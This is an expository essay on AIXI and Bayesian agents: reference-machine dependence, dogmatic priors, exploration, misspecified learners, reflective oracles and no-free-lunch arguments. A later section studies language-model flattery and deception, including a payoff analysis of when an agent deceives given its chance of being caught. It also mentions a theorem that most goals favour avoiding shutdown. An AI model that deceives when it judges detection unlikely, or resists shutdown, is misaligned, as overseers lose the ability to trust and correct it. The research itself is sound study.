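AIXI favours worlds with short programs, but which programs are short depends on the universal computer $U$, known as the *reference machine*. AIXI's definition leaves the choice of machine open. In the lever example, the program under which the right lever gives 1 was one bit longer than its rival. On another machine, it could be one bit shorter. The right lever would then have a 2/3 chance of giving 1, and AIXI would pull it even with only one cycle left.

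One can test the choice of machine like any other assumption, by changing it and rederiving the result. Changing the machine does limited damage to a program that only predicts, but it can determine everything an agent ever does.

### Why a predictor recovers from a bad machine

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 predictor is roughly AIXI without the actions. It reads a sequence of bits and predicts the next one from the programs that match the sequence so far, weighting them by length as AIXI does.

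Suppose we replace $U$ with another universal machine, $V$. Because $V$ is universal, it can run an interpreter, which is a program that makes $V$ behave like $U$. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, any program for $U$ will also run on $V$ with the interpreter in front of it, at a cost of $c$ extra bits. Write $K_U(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence $x$ on $U$. Then

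$$K_V(x)\le K_U(x)+c,$$

and $c$ is the same for every $x$. The argument also works in the other direction, with a different constant. This is the *invariance theorem*: changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits.

This implies a limit on errors. Suppose a program of length $\ell$ generates the sequence, and the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight behind it. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1. Whenever the predictor is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit had at least half of the remaining weight, and they are eliminated. After $n$ errors, the remaining weight is therefore at most $2^{-n}$. The correct program is never eliminated and has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so $n$ cannot exceed $\ell$. If the program has 50 bits on $U$ and the interpreter has 1,000, the predictor makes at most 50 errors with $U$ and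 1,050 with $V$, even if the sequence goes on forever.

When the sequence involves chance, even someone who knows the true probabilities will make errors. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the number of additional errors Solomonoff's predictor makes grows at most with the square root of the number of these unavoidable errors.

Despite these results, the choice of machine still has a lot of influence on early predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. In an example from *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), a "natural" machine predicts another zero after a run of zeros, but on a "gruesome" machine the shortest program matching the run might switch to ones. The choice of machine therefore determines what the predictor expects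 after ten bits, though it doesn't affect the conclusion that the predictor will eventually stop making errors. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests reducing the early influence by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the sequence, so that the predictor never starts from a short one.

### Building a dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no invariance theorem of this kind. For any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, they constructed a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it. In their set-up, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, so the value also lies between 0 and 1.

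Let $\xi$ be AIXI's original mixture of all the worlds it considers. The first step is to define a new world, $\nu$, that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. Because $\pi$ is computable, a program can check whether the agent has deviated from it, so $\nu$ is one of the worlds that AIXI considers.

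The second step is to mix the new world with the original prior, using a small positive number $\varepsilon$:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The two weights don't add up to 1, but only their ratio matters here. Every world with positive probability under $\xi$ also has positive probability under $\xi'$, so AIXI's hypothesis class is as large as before.

Now let the agent follow $\pi$ for a while, and call the resulting history $h$. By construction, $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$, so Bayesian updating gives $\nu$ the weight

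$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which leaves $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. The probability of the history cancels out, so these weights are the same after a million cycles as at the start.

Continuing with $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu$ and $\xi$, so the threat of hell does not reduce it. Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weights on $\nu$ and $\xi$ are about 0.91 and 0.09, and deviating is worth at most about 0.09. AIXI will then follow $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.1.

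Suppose $\pi$ is "always pull the left lever", the left lever gives 0.5 each time, and the right lever would give 1. AIXI pulls left forever and earns half of what it could. Three remaining cycles were enough to make it try the right lever with the original prior, but no lifetime is long enough with the dogmatic prior, because a longer future would also mean a longer time in hell.

### Why evidence never corrects the belief

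Unlike the walker, who gave unsettled weather a probability of zero, AIXI still gives the ordinary worlds a probability of 9 per cent, and one pull of the right lever would refute $\nu$. But $\nu$ and $\xi$ disagree only about what happens after a deviation, and AIXI never deviates. AIXI sees only what its own actions reveal, whereas Solomonoff's predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses, just as the walker, with or without an umbrella, finds out whether it rained.

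Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. In the example, AIXI learns that always pulling left yields 0.5, but not what pulling right would have yielded.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a dogmatic prior for $\pi$ will also get only a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half. Yet the dogmatic machine differs little from the original by the standard of the invariance theorem. They calculate that it can run any program for the original machine with $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits, which is four bits when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Four extra bits of program length would add at most four errors for Solomonoff's predictor.

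The difference comes from AIXI taking later rewards into account. An AIXI that maximises only the next reward succeeds at this task. When it expects $\pi$ to get the next bit wrong, it loses nothing by deviating, because later punishments don't count in its objective.

The same thing can happen to much simpler agents. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated a Bayesian agent in a small maze with a dispenser that often gave 100 points. The agent's prior assigned a high probability, though less than 1, to the squares next to it being traps where it would lose 5 points per cycle forever. It lost only 1 point per cycle by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the whole run, even though the maze had no traps. The result shows that the effect can occur with finitely many hypotheses and limited computing. It doesn't show that such priors are likely to arise by accident, because Aslanides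 chose this one to produce the effect.

### What happens to the claim that AIXI is optimal

The Legg-Hutter score also weights worlds by program length, so it depends on the reference machine. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if the score uses the same machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that with a different machine, AIXI's score can be almost as low as possible. For example, AIXI can score this low if it has a dogmatic prior for a computable policy that scores close to the minimum.

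Another way is to keep AIXI the same and change how it is scored. In one possible world, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If a machine gives this world a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, there is also a machine that gives it nearly the highest possible score. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter rated very low, could therefore score close to the maximum, and so could a program that does nothing.

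*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats the score as a formal definition of intelligence and holds that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because it is based on algorithmic information theory. That is a reason to favour simple worlds, but it does not determine which machine to use for measuring simplicity. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine.

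Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This holds for any choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the worlds include all computable ones. If a rival does better in some world than the policy of always pulling left, it must pull right at some point. Some computable world reproduces the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that pulls left and 0 forever to one that pulls right. The rival does worse in that world, so it does not do at least as well in every world. The same argument works for every other policy, so Hutter's theorem, though correct, does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that never does anything.

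### Are the bad machines too contrived to matter?

One might object that nobody would build AIXI on the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, and they say the same of another machine in their paper, which looks even stranger. This one gives an AIXI that lives for a fixed number of cycles, $m$, what they call an *indifference prior*. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions. With two levers, a key bit of 0 leaves the levers as they are for one cycle, and a 1 swaps them. Each cycle has its own key bit, and 0 and 1 have equal weight, so the agent always expects the same from either lever. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. This machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ cycles.

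But excluding such machines requires a definition of a natural machine, and there is no agreed one. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010. He considered a random process that moves from one universal machine to another, with probabilities that depend on how short a program the first machine needs to simulate the second. The natural machines would be those the process favours in the long run. Leike and Hutter report, however, that the process has no stable long-run distribution.

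Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. This leaves open which machine is the standard. It also fails to exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies. A program for "always pull left" is short, so the standard machine needs few additional bits to simulate the dogmatic one, and the dogmatic machine needs only four bits to simulate the standard one when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

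*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. This would keep the constants in theorems about prediction small, but the four-bit example shows that small constants are not enough for an agent that acts. Giving AIXI a library of scientific knowledge before it starts, as one can with a predictor, would not help either. If it reads the library while following $\pi$, the books are equally probable under $\nu$ and $\xi$, so reading them does not change the weights.

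Even with an agreed natural machine, AIXI would not learn to act optimally in every computable world. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent does so, whatever its prior. Leike's thesis gives a version of the proof in which exploring means going without reward for a while. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, and trying the right one has so far brought only a long wait and no reward. At some point the agent decides that further attempts are not worth the lost reward and never tries again. But in another computable world, which looks the same up to the last attempt, the right lever then starts to lead to a reward of 1 in every cycle. In that world, the agent falls short of the best policy by 0.5 per cycle forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

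The objection therefore has some force against the most extreme results, since a sensible designer would avoid a prior that makes AIXI obey an arbitrary policy. But the general claim that AIXI learns to act optimally is still false, whatever the prior.

### Exploration as a repair

The obvious remedy for an agent that never tries the alternatives is to make it try them. Two well-known methods do this, with guarantees that hold for every reference machine. Both use the agent's *effective horizon*, which is how far ahead it has to plan to capture nearly all of the value of its future.

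Tor Lattimore's *BayesExp* acts like AIXI most of the time, but it also tracks how much it could expect to learn by exploring. When this exceeds a threshold, it ignores rewards for one effective horizon and gathers as much information as it can. The threshold falls towards zero over time. Lattimore proved that the average gap between the value of BayesExp's policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the true world is in the agent's hypothesis class and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grew as fast as the agent's age, each burst of exploration could take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far.

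The other repair, *Thompson sampling*, picks one world at random according to the agent's current probabilities, follows the best policy for that world for one effective horizon, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior and $\varepsilon=0.1$, about one pick in eleven comes from the original mixture. The first time such a pick favours the right lever, the agent pulls it, receives 1, and permanently discards $\nu$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap between Thompson sampling and the best policy shrinks to zero. This proof also assumes that the true world is in the hypothesis class, but it does not restrict the growth of the horizon. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes that both repairs require the designer to choose an additional set of numbers, the exploration schedule.

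An agent that is guaranteed to perform well in the distant future can still perform poorly for any finite length of time. In the maze simulations, Aslanides found that Thompson sampling did much worse than an ordinary Bayesian agent with a reasonable prior. In fifty runs, it never found the dispenser within the first fifty cycles. It picked a square, went there and waited for the rest of its planning horizon, ten to fifteen cycles. Four cycles without a reward were enough to be 99 per cent sure that the dispenser was somewhere else.

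A more serious difficulty is that some worlds really do contain hell. The two repairs will eventually test almost anything that might be better, and Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions that are very likely, by its own estimate, to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee doesn't discourage this, because once an agent is stuck in a trap where every action gives 0, all actions are equally good and the agent counts as acting optimally. Leike's thesis credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the statement that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

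To show that an exploring agent also collects nearly as much reward as the best policy would have, the thesis assumes that the world is *recoverable*, meaning that an agent that has behaved badly for a long time can switch to the best policy and still get most of the value that was available. It also places conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards. Without recoverability, the guarantee is impossible. If one action leads to a reward of 1 forever in one world and 0 forever in another, and the other action does the reverse, no policy can do well in both worlds.

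Plain Bayesian agents can also do well if they can always recover from their mistakes. Hutter proved that such an agent learns to act optimally, whatever its prior, if every world in its hypothesis class has finitely many states that the agent can keep returning to, and if its effective horizon grows without limit. As the horizon grows, exploration takes up a vanishing share of the future the agent cares about. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these worlds.

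## A true world missing from the agent's hypotheses

The guarantees for BayesExp and Thompson sampling require the true world to be in the agent's hypothesis class. A learner is *well-specified* if it meets this condition and *misspecified* otherwise. AIXI's class contains every computable world, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it is not in the class.

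### What a well-specified learner can count on

Suppose a learner watches someone toss a fair coin and considers three hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. It gives the correct one a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000 and splits the rest equally between the other two. A head followed by a tail has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the coin is fair, and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if the chance of heads is 0.3. Each such pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 over 0.3 by 0.25/0.21, or about 1.19. These odds start at about 500 to 1 against the fair coin. After 200 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, they are about 75,000 to 1 in its favour.

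This works for any true hypothesis with a positive prior. The probability that a Bayesian learner gives to a series of observations is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Here it is at least a thousandth of the probability under the true hypothesis, however long the series. If the learner kept making wrong predictions, its probability for the series would keep shrinking relative to the true hypothesis's and eventually fall below that limit, so its predictions must converge on the correct ones. For an agent, the argument covers only the results of actions it takes, which is why it did not help AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

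### Berk's theorem

Without the correct hypothesis, the learner considers only 0.3 and 0.8, which start with equal probabilities. A head and a tail together have probability 0.21 under the first hypothesis and 0.16 under the second, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by about 1.31. If 100 tosses split evenly, the odds reach $(0.21/0.16)^{50}$, or about 800,000 to 1, and the learner is almost certain of a false hypothesis.

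Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied learners like this one. Under certain conditions, Berk proved, the learner's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the hypothesis class, the prior and the true source of the data. The usual way to identify this set is by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how much worse a hypothesis $Q$ predicts, on average, than the true probabilities $P$:

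$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.087 for the hypothesis of 0.3 and 0.223 for that of 0.8. The expected logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.3 therefore grows by the difference, 0.136, with each toss. After 100 tosses it is 13.6, which again corresponds to odds of about 800,000 to 1. About one in ten runs of 100 tosses has 57 or more heads, which would make the learner favour 0.8, but such exceptions become rarer with more tosses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that in much richer classes of hypotheses, beliefs also concentrate on those with the smallest divergence, under conditions on the class and the prior.

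If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner's beliefs may never settle on one of them. Berk gave an example in which beliefs do not converge, and coins provide another. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which makes the odds nearly 5,000 to 1 one way or the other. Heads and tails will keep exchanging the lead, so the learner will become almost certain of each hypothesis in turn, forever.

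How much misspecification harms a learner depends on its task. The learner that has settled on 0.3 will always guess tails, and it will be right half the time, which is the best anyone can do with a fair coin. Now suppose it can buy tickets for 65 pence that pay £1 if the next toss is tails. It values each ticket at 70 pence, so it keeps buying them and loses 15 pence per toss on average. More tosses will not stop it, because the only hypothesis in its class under which the bet is bad is 0.8, which fits the data even worse.

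### Why AIXI does not fit into its own hypothesis class

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so making AIXI computable, to let its class include it, would limit what it can learn. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The second program's output is a computable sequence, and the first program gets every bit of it wrong. A learner that does learn every computable sequence therefore has to be more powerful than any program in its class.

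In one example, two copies of AIXI play *matching pennies*, a game in which each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Each copy is part of the other's environment, and no program can reproduce its behaviour exactly. Both copies are therefore misspecified, even though the rules of the game fit into a few lines of code.

The difficulty also affects ordinary computers. A laptop whose hypotheses are all the programs of a given length that finish within a second needs far more than a second to run them all, so its hypotheses do not include an identical laptop doing the same thing. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) remarks that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. The assumption that AIXI is well-specified therefore holds only in special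 cases, such as when it plays a computable game alone, and fails when it plays against an equally powerful agent.

AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't expect anything on the screen to change how they think. A real machine runs on hardware that its own actions might damage. *Embedded agency* is the study of agents that are part of the world they act in.

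### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to make AIXI part of the world it models is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations and rewards. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the programs it considers. *Joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, treats the history of actions, observations and rewards as one sequence that a single program might have produced. It still chooses actions to maximise expected reward, but its actions now also count as evidence about the world, because a program that predicted them well gains weight.

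Many researchers had assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter found a failure in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent chooses action 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, because the program that copies its input is short and no observation contradicts it. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards goes to 0.

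No program can generate such a sequence of actions. If one could, the whole history would be computable and joint AIXI would learn it. The problem comes from programs that fit the history so far but then keep running without producing any more output. They take up some of the weight, so the probabilities of the possible next rewards add up to less than 1. A suitably chosen sequence of actions can repeatedly make this missing share large.

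The repair is to *normalise*, or divide each probability by the sum of the probabilities of all possible next symbols. If the correct reward has probability 0.60, the wrong one has 0.01 and the remaining 0.39 is missing, normalising raises the correct reward's probability to 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictions converge on the correct ones in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

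The negative result is also limited, because its proof allows an adversary to pick the actions. A real joint AIXI would pick its own and may never produce a damaging sequence. Wyeth and Hutter have proved that the usual guarantee is gone, but they have not proved that the agent fails, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

### The grain of truth

Game theorists, who had always assumed that the world contains other agents, ran into the same problem. Their central concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who begin by guessing at each other's strategies. They proved that in an infinitely repeated game, such players will eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium if they know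 their own payoffs and maximise expected utility. The proof assumes that each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, a positive probability for what the others will actually do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Kalai and Lehrer considered players who cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is a strategy of the same kind. If both players believe they face such a strategy, each will respond with one, so both beliefs contain a grain of truth.

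This no longer holds when the class is slightly larger. Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is enough. A player who has defected against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by cooperating again, so the best response may be to defect for a while and then cooperate, which no strategy in the enlarged class does. Including every possible strategy would not help, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

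John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty is general. In matching pennies, for example, if neither player randomises and the first learns to predict the second, the first then wins every round, so the second is playing badly. Two players who don't randomise therefore cannot both predict each other and both play well. Nachbar's theorem covers a wide range of repeated games. It shows that no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once: players learn to predict each other; they always have a nearly best response available; making a simple change to a strategy in the class, such as renaming the actions, gives another strategy in the class; and every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there, which takes only actions that the original takes with at least some fixed probability.

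In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young identified another obstacle. A rational player randomises only between actions of exactly equal value. Shifting the payoffs in matching pennies by tiny random amounts will almost certainly make the values differ, so neither player will randomise and they will not learn to predict each other.

### Reflective oracles

The solution came from the *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?" The program may itself consult the oracle, which can seem paradoxical. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction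 by answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the definition allows the oracle to give any answer when the true probability equals $p$.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be their expected values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

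$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If $\alpha$ is better, the answer is yes, and if $\beta$ is better, it is no. If the two are equally good, the oracle may randomise, which does no harm because either action is optimal. Ties like this were one of the obstacles to computing AIXI.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein studied the class of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. They showed that it contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses of agents that are uncertain which strategies in the class they face. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either because, according to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary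 Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values of the two actions in matching pennies exactly equal. They also note that the class is countable, so it cannot accommodate payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers.

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result follows immediately for such agents. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, found that it had not fully formulated or proved this claim. They proved that such agents approach a Nash equilibrium when they know the repeated game but not each other's strategies.

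If the players also have to learn the rules, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they come close to a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play matching pennies without knowing it, each with a dogmatic prior of the kind described above. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and could win all of them by always showing heads, but both agents keep to their routines because their priors lead them to expect a bad outcome if they deviate. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem too, and come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

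This is an advance on AIXI, whose theory could not accommodate another agent as powerful as itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate their answers. But the agents still have unlimited computing power, and the theorems describe only their behaviour in the long run. The most questionable assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers to the same question. If the second player used a different oracle, its strategy might fall outside the first player's class, which would then lack a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human players. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

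### Cooperating with a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint AIXI's approach, in which agents predict their own actions along with everything else, with the use of reflective oracles to secure a grain of truth. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. Universes with shorter programs get more weight. This favours universes whose agents resemble one another, because a program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones.

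This can change what the agents do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs above, and believes that, whichever choice it makes, its opponent will make the same one with probability $q$. Its expected payoff is $3q$ from cooperating and $q+5(1-q)$ from defecting, so cooperating is better when $q$ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself will cooperate. In the standard theory it would defect, since defecting has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

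To get from defection to cooperation, Meulemans and colleagues had to change the agent's rule of choice as well as its hypotheses. Their calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence about the opponent's, as in *evidential decision theory*. Under *causal decision theory*, only the effects of a choice matter. The agent's move has no effect on the copy's, so a causal agent defects even if it knows it is playing against a copy. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

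They prove that their agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Those beliefs may be wrong about choices the agent never makes. For example, an agent that always cooperates does not find out whether its opponent would have defected along with it.

### Misspecified agents that choose their own data

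Berk's learner could not influence the coin it watched. In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo extended the idea to agents whose actions determine what they see. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, as they defined it, an agent behaves in the way that looks best under whichever of its hypotheses best fits the data its behaviour produces. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this concept to explain why language models flatter, make things up and deceive.

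In their model of flattery, an assistant can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and the user then approves or disapproves. Let $p_S$ be the true chance of approval for agreeing and $p_H$ the chance for correcting. The assistant's hypotheses have only one adjustable number, $\theta$. It believes that agreeing earns approval with probability $\theta$ and correcting with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent a user who likes both. If it agrees in a fraction $\pi$ of cases, the best-fitting value is

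$$\theta^*=\pi p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree whenever $\theta^*$ is above one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement 70 per cent of the time and of correction 90 per cent. An assistant that always agrees will estimate $\theta=0.7$, conclude that correcting would earn approval only 30 per cent of the time, and keep agreeing. One that always corrects will estimate $\theta=0.1$ and keep correcting. If users rarely approve of either action, the assistant never settles on one, because trying either makes the other look better.

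| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Assistant that knows both chances | Assistant with one adjustable number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | corrects | corrects |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | corrects | either, depending on how it starts |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | corrects | switches back and forth |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | agrees | agrees |

An assistant that knows the true chances is honest whenever $p_H$ is greater than $p_S$. Xu and colleagues prove that the misspecified assistant is sure to end up honest only if $p_H$ is above one half and $p_S$ is below it.

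Exploration helped agents with dogmatic priors because they already had the right hypothesis and lacked only the data. It may not help here, because the assistant can have plenty of data and still lack the right hypothesis. Suppose the assistant in the second row corrects users in one case out of five. It now observes that correcting earns approval 90 per cent of the time. But the best-fitting $\theta$ is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, so it still prefers to agree. It would have to correct users in more than a third of cases before the evidence led it to prefer correcting them.

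The theorem depends heavily on the single adjustable number. An assistant that kept a separate tally for each action would be well-specified, and with enough exploration it would learn to be honest in the first three rows. Xu and colleagues chose this misspecification as a simple and representative example, but did not show that language models have it. They explain hallucination (made-up answers) with the same theorem, replacing agreement with fluent falsehood.

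The experimenters tested the predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A user made a false statement, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree or correct. It then received a score of 0 or 1. The chance of scoring 1 depended on the choice, and the experimenters varied the chances for agreeing and correcting over a ten-by-ten grid. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see the last ten. The results followed the predicted pattern. The models almost always corrected the user when only correcting was likely to score 1, and mostly agreed when only agreeing was. Their behaviour varied from run to run when both choices were likely to score 1, and they switched between choices most often when neither was.

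The pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit much simpler explanations. A rule that repeats an action while it mostly earns points, and otherwise tries the other, would produce all four results without any model of the user. A well-specified learner that seldom explores would do the same, at least where both actions earn many points, because after ten rounds of agreeing it has no record of what correcting earns. The experiment shows that these models do not behave like agents that know the true chances, but it does not establish that a false model of the user is the reason.

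The second half of *Epistemic Traps* concerns deception. An agent can act honestly for a guaranteed 10 points, or deceive and get 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Deceiving is worth more on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.45. The agent's hypotheses restrict that chance to some range. If the whole range lies below 0.45, the agent deceives forever, however often it gets caught, because its estimate of the chance can't rise above the top of the range. If the whole range lies above 0.45, the agent is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is stable when the true chance of getting caught is high, but an honest agent never tests the risk, so an optimistic belief could still lead it to deceive.

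In the corresponding experiment, models with an overconfident range deceived nearly all the time even when detection was certain, and models with a pessimistic range almost never deceived even when there was no risk. But the experimenters set these ranges through instructions. They told the overconfident models that they were structurally optimistic, that they put the risk below 10 per cent and that they rarely changed their minds, even after failures. They told the pessimistic models that safety was their highest priority and that the risk was above 90 per cent. The results therefore show that the models followed their instructions, but are little evidence of whether models have such limits on their beliefs without being told to.

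Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should build pessimistic limits into an agent's beliefs instead of relying on rewards. This works in their model, but the threshold of 0.45 depends on the payoffs. If successful deception were worth 2,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would rise to about 0.95. An agent that put the risk at 90 per cent, which would have stayed honest under the original payoffs, would now deceive, because it would expect 110 points from deceiving and 10 from honesty.

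## Giving every goal or every world equal weight

A theorist who does not know which world an agent is in, or what the agent wants, may give every possibility equal weight. Two well-known theorems rest on this assumption. According to one, no method of learning from examples is better on average than any other. According to the other, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Both proofs are correct, but equal weighting is an assumption, and a theorist can work out the results again with different weights.

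### Three mushrooms

In *supervised learning*, a program learns from inputs labelled with the right answers, then predicts the labels of inputs it was not trained on. David Wolpert published a *no-free-lunch theorem* about such programs in 1996, and three inputs are enough to show how it works.

A forager wants to know which of three kinds of mushroom are edible. She has labels for the first two and must guess the third. There are $2^3=8$ ways to label the three kinds edible or inedible. If the first two are edible, only two of the eight fit, one with the third edible and one with it inedible. If these two have equal weight, any guess is wrong half the time. The same is true after any other pair of labels. Averaged over all eight labellings, a forager who expects the third kind to resemble the first two does no better than one who expects it to differ, or one who tosses a coin.

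Wolpert's theorem covers any number of inputs, as long as only mistakes on unseen inputs count and the scoring of mistakes meets some common conditions. It also applies to ways of choosing between learning algorithms. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists with the same favourite algorithms. One uses *cross-validation*, which means hiding part of the data, testing each algorithm on it and picking the best. The other runs the same test but picks the worst. With equal weights, we have no reason to prefer the first scientist's predictions.

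The weights can instead favour simple labellings, with all-yes and all-no given 1/4 each and the other six labellings 1/12 each. The first two labels then agree with probability 2/3, and when they do, the third matches them with probability 3/4. When they disagree, the third is still equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

| Guess about the third mushroom when the first two agree | Error with equal weights | Error when simple labellings get more weight |
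|---|---|---|
| Same as the first two | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Opposite to the first two | 1/2 | 3/4 |
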